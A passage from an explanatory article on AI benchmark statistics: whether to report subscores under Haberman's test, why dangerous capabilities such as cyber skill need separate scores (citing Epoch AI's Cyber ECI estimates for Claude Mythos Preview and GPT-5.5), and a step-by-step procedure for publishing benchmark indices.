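| 0.73 (Epoch AI's median) | 0.93 |
| 0.50 (MATH and MuSR, full leaderboard) | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.64 (MATH and MuSR, 188 models) | 0.42 |

These values are approximate for real benchmarks, because the theorem uses ordinary correlations and the published correlations are rank correlations. For the 188 models, the best possible composite of MATH and MuSR would share only about 18% of its variance with either test, so an evaluator comparing those models should report the two scores separately. Across the full leaderboard, a single score represents both tests fairly well.

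### Haberman's test for subscores

Schools and licensing bodies have long faced a similar decision about whether to report subscores, since students want to know which subjects to study after an exam. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) gives two reasons not to report a subscore. It may be too unreliable, or the total score may already contain the same information. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005) proposes a test, based on the size of prediction errors, that checks for both problems at once.

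An observed subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the true subscore, the score a test-taker would get without measurement error, better than the total score does. The proportional reduction in mean squared error measures accuracy by comparing a prediction's errors with those from predicting the average for everyone. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) notes that for the best predictor, this reduction equals the squared correlation between the true score and the prediction. For the observed subscore, it is the reliability.

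In the invented suite, the mathematics ability behind the three mathematics benchmarks has a variance of 0.79. The average of all six benchmarks has a variance of 0.77, and its covariance with mathematics ability is 0.735, halfway between 0.79 and 0.68.

| Predictor of mathematics ability | Calculation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One mathematics benchmark | 0.79 / 1 | 0.79 |
| Average of two mathematics benchmarks | 0.79 / 0.895 | 0.88 |
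| Average of all six benchmarks | 0.735² / (0.79 × 0.77) | 0.89 |
| Average of three mathematics benchmarks | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.92 |

The average of three mathematics benchmarks is worth reporting because it is a better guide to mathematics ability than the total score. A single mathematics benchmark is clearly a worse guide than the total, and an average of two is slightly worse.

This assumes that the specific part of each score is error. If Math 1 instead has a reliability of 0.90, its own score is better than the total for someone interested in exactly what Math 1 measures. It explains 0.90 of the variance in that narrower ability, while the total explains 0.82. A benchmark can therefore be an adequate measure of a narrower ability, such as geometry, even if it is an inadequate measure of mathematics.

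The margin between 0.92 and 0.89 is small. If mathematics and coding benchmarks correlated at more than 0.73 instead of 0.68, the total would predict mathematics ability better than the three-benchmark average. Chance could easily produce such a difference in a table of a few dozen models. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to check with standard statistical tests whether a subscore's advantage is more than chance.

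Haberman also considers combining the subscore with the total. In the invented suite, the best combination of the mathematics and coding averages explains 0.93 of the variance in mathematics ability. The weights are 0.78 for the mathematics average and 0.17 for the coding average, which give the example model a mathematics estimate of 1.66. The gain is small here but would be larger for a subject with only one or two benchmarks. Combining also moves an unusual model's estimate towards the usual pattern, so a reader looking for unusual models needs the uncombined subscore as well.

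Epoch AI already publishes subscores for mathematics and software engineering. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each subscore keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from the benchmarks in one subject. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Comparing the two scores partly avoids Lewis's objection, because stretching their shared scale would change the size of the gap but not which score is higher. Epoch AI sets the subscores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether mathematics is improving faster than coding. It requires only two benchmarks in a subject, which would not be enough in the invented suite.

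### Scores to report separately in every case

Haberman's test measures average accuracy across all test-takers, so it can reject a score that would reveal one dangerous exception. Suppose that 99 out of 100 models have exactly the hacking ability that their total predicts, and the last model's ability is three standard deviations higher than predicted. The total still explains about 91% of the variance in hacking ability. A hacking subscore with a reliability of 0.90 would therefore fail the test, even though the last model's deviation is more than nine times the subscore's typical measurement error.

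People who evaluate dangerous capabilities mainly need to find such exceptions. Some developers have published safety frameworks that name particular capabilities in advance, such as helping people who have basic technical training make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum describes these as capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. A composite index can't show whether a model has one of them. In a plain average of 59 benchmarks, a 30-point jump on each of two hacking tests would raise the result by only about 1 point.

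A separate score can be useful for an ability that the general score barely covers. The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI built a Cyber ECI from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, and has since expanded it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capability (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). These figures assume a straight trend, so they depend partly on the score's scale.

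Some people concluded that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equal after comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or after using benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum. A separate score is therefore useful only if its tests are hard enough to distinguish the newest models.

Even a cyber score can be too broad. Most benchmarks in the Cyber ECI test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, not whether it can find new ones. Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still difficult enough. Companies reported many more flaws after Mythos Preview came out, but they were also spending much more on the search. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws but left open how much better it was at finding them.

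### A procedure for choosing and publishing scores

1. Choose the models to match the decision. Someone buying a leading model needs a comparison of current leading models, while a study of long-term progress needs older ones too. Repeat the main analysis with one model per family.

2. Before seeing the results, list the capabilities to report separately in every case, including dangerous ones. With twenty subscores and 95% intervals, about one true value will fall outside its interval by chance, so picking out the most striking result afterwards is misleading.

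3. Run the models under the same conditions and repeat some tests to measure the error. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score across settings, which favours models with more attempts. The best of four equally good runs is on average about one standard deviation too high.

4. Correct the scores for guessing and known errors in the questions, and remove any composite whose parts are already in the table. Then look for benchmarks that rank models almost identically, within several sets of models as well as overall. Average each such group and give it one weight, which keeps the extra data without counting the same information twice.

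5. Calculate the index and explain the reason for its weights. Recalculate it with other reasonable weights and with each benchmark left out. If the leader changes, report a leading group instead of a single winner.

6. Apply Haberman's test to each proposed subscore outside the list from step 2, and check the result on models left out of the calculation. If a subscore fails, add more tests of that ability or leave it out of the summary. A failed subscore is not a reason to stop running its benchmarks.

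7. Publish the raw scores with test dates, settings and numbers of questions, and mark missing results as missing. Nine correct answers out of 10 and nine out of 30 are very different results, as *How Are Subscores Reported?* points out.

8. Beside the raw scores, publish the index, the subscores that passed and every score from the list in step 2, all with intervals. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7, with an interval of 140.9 to 143.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3. Overlapping intervals do not settle which model is better, so also give the estimated probability that one is ahead of the other. Keep old versions of the index available, because adding models or benchmarks can change values that are already public.
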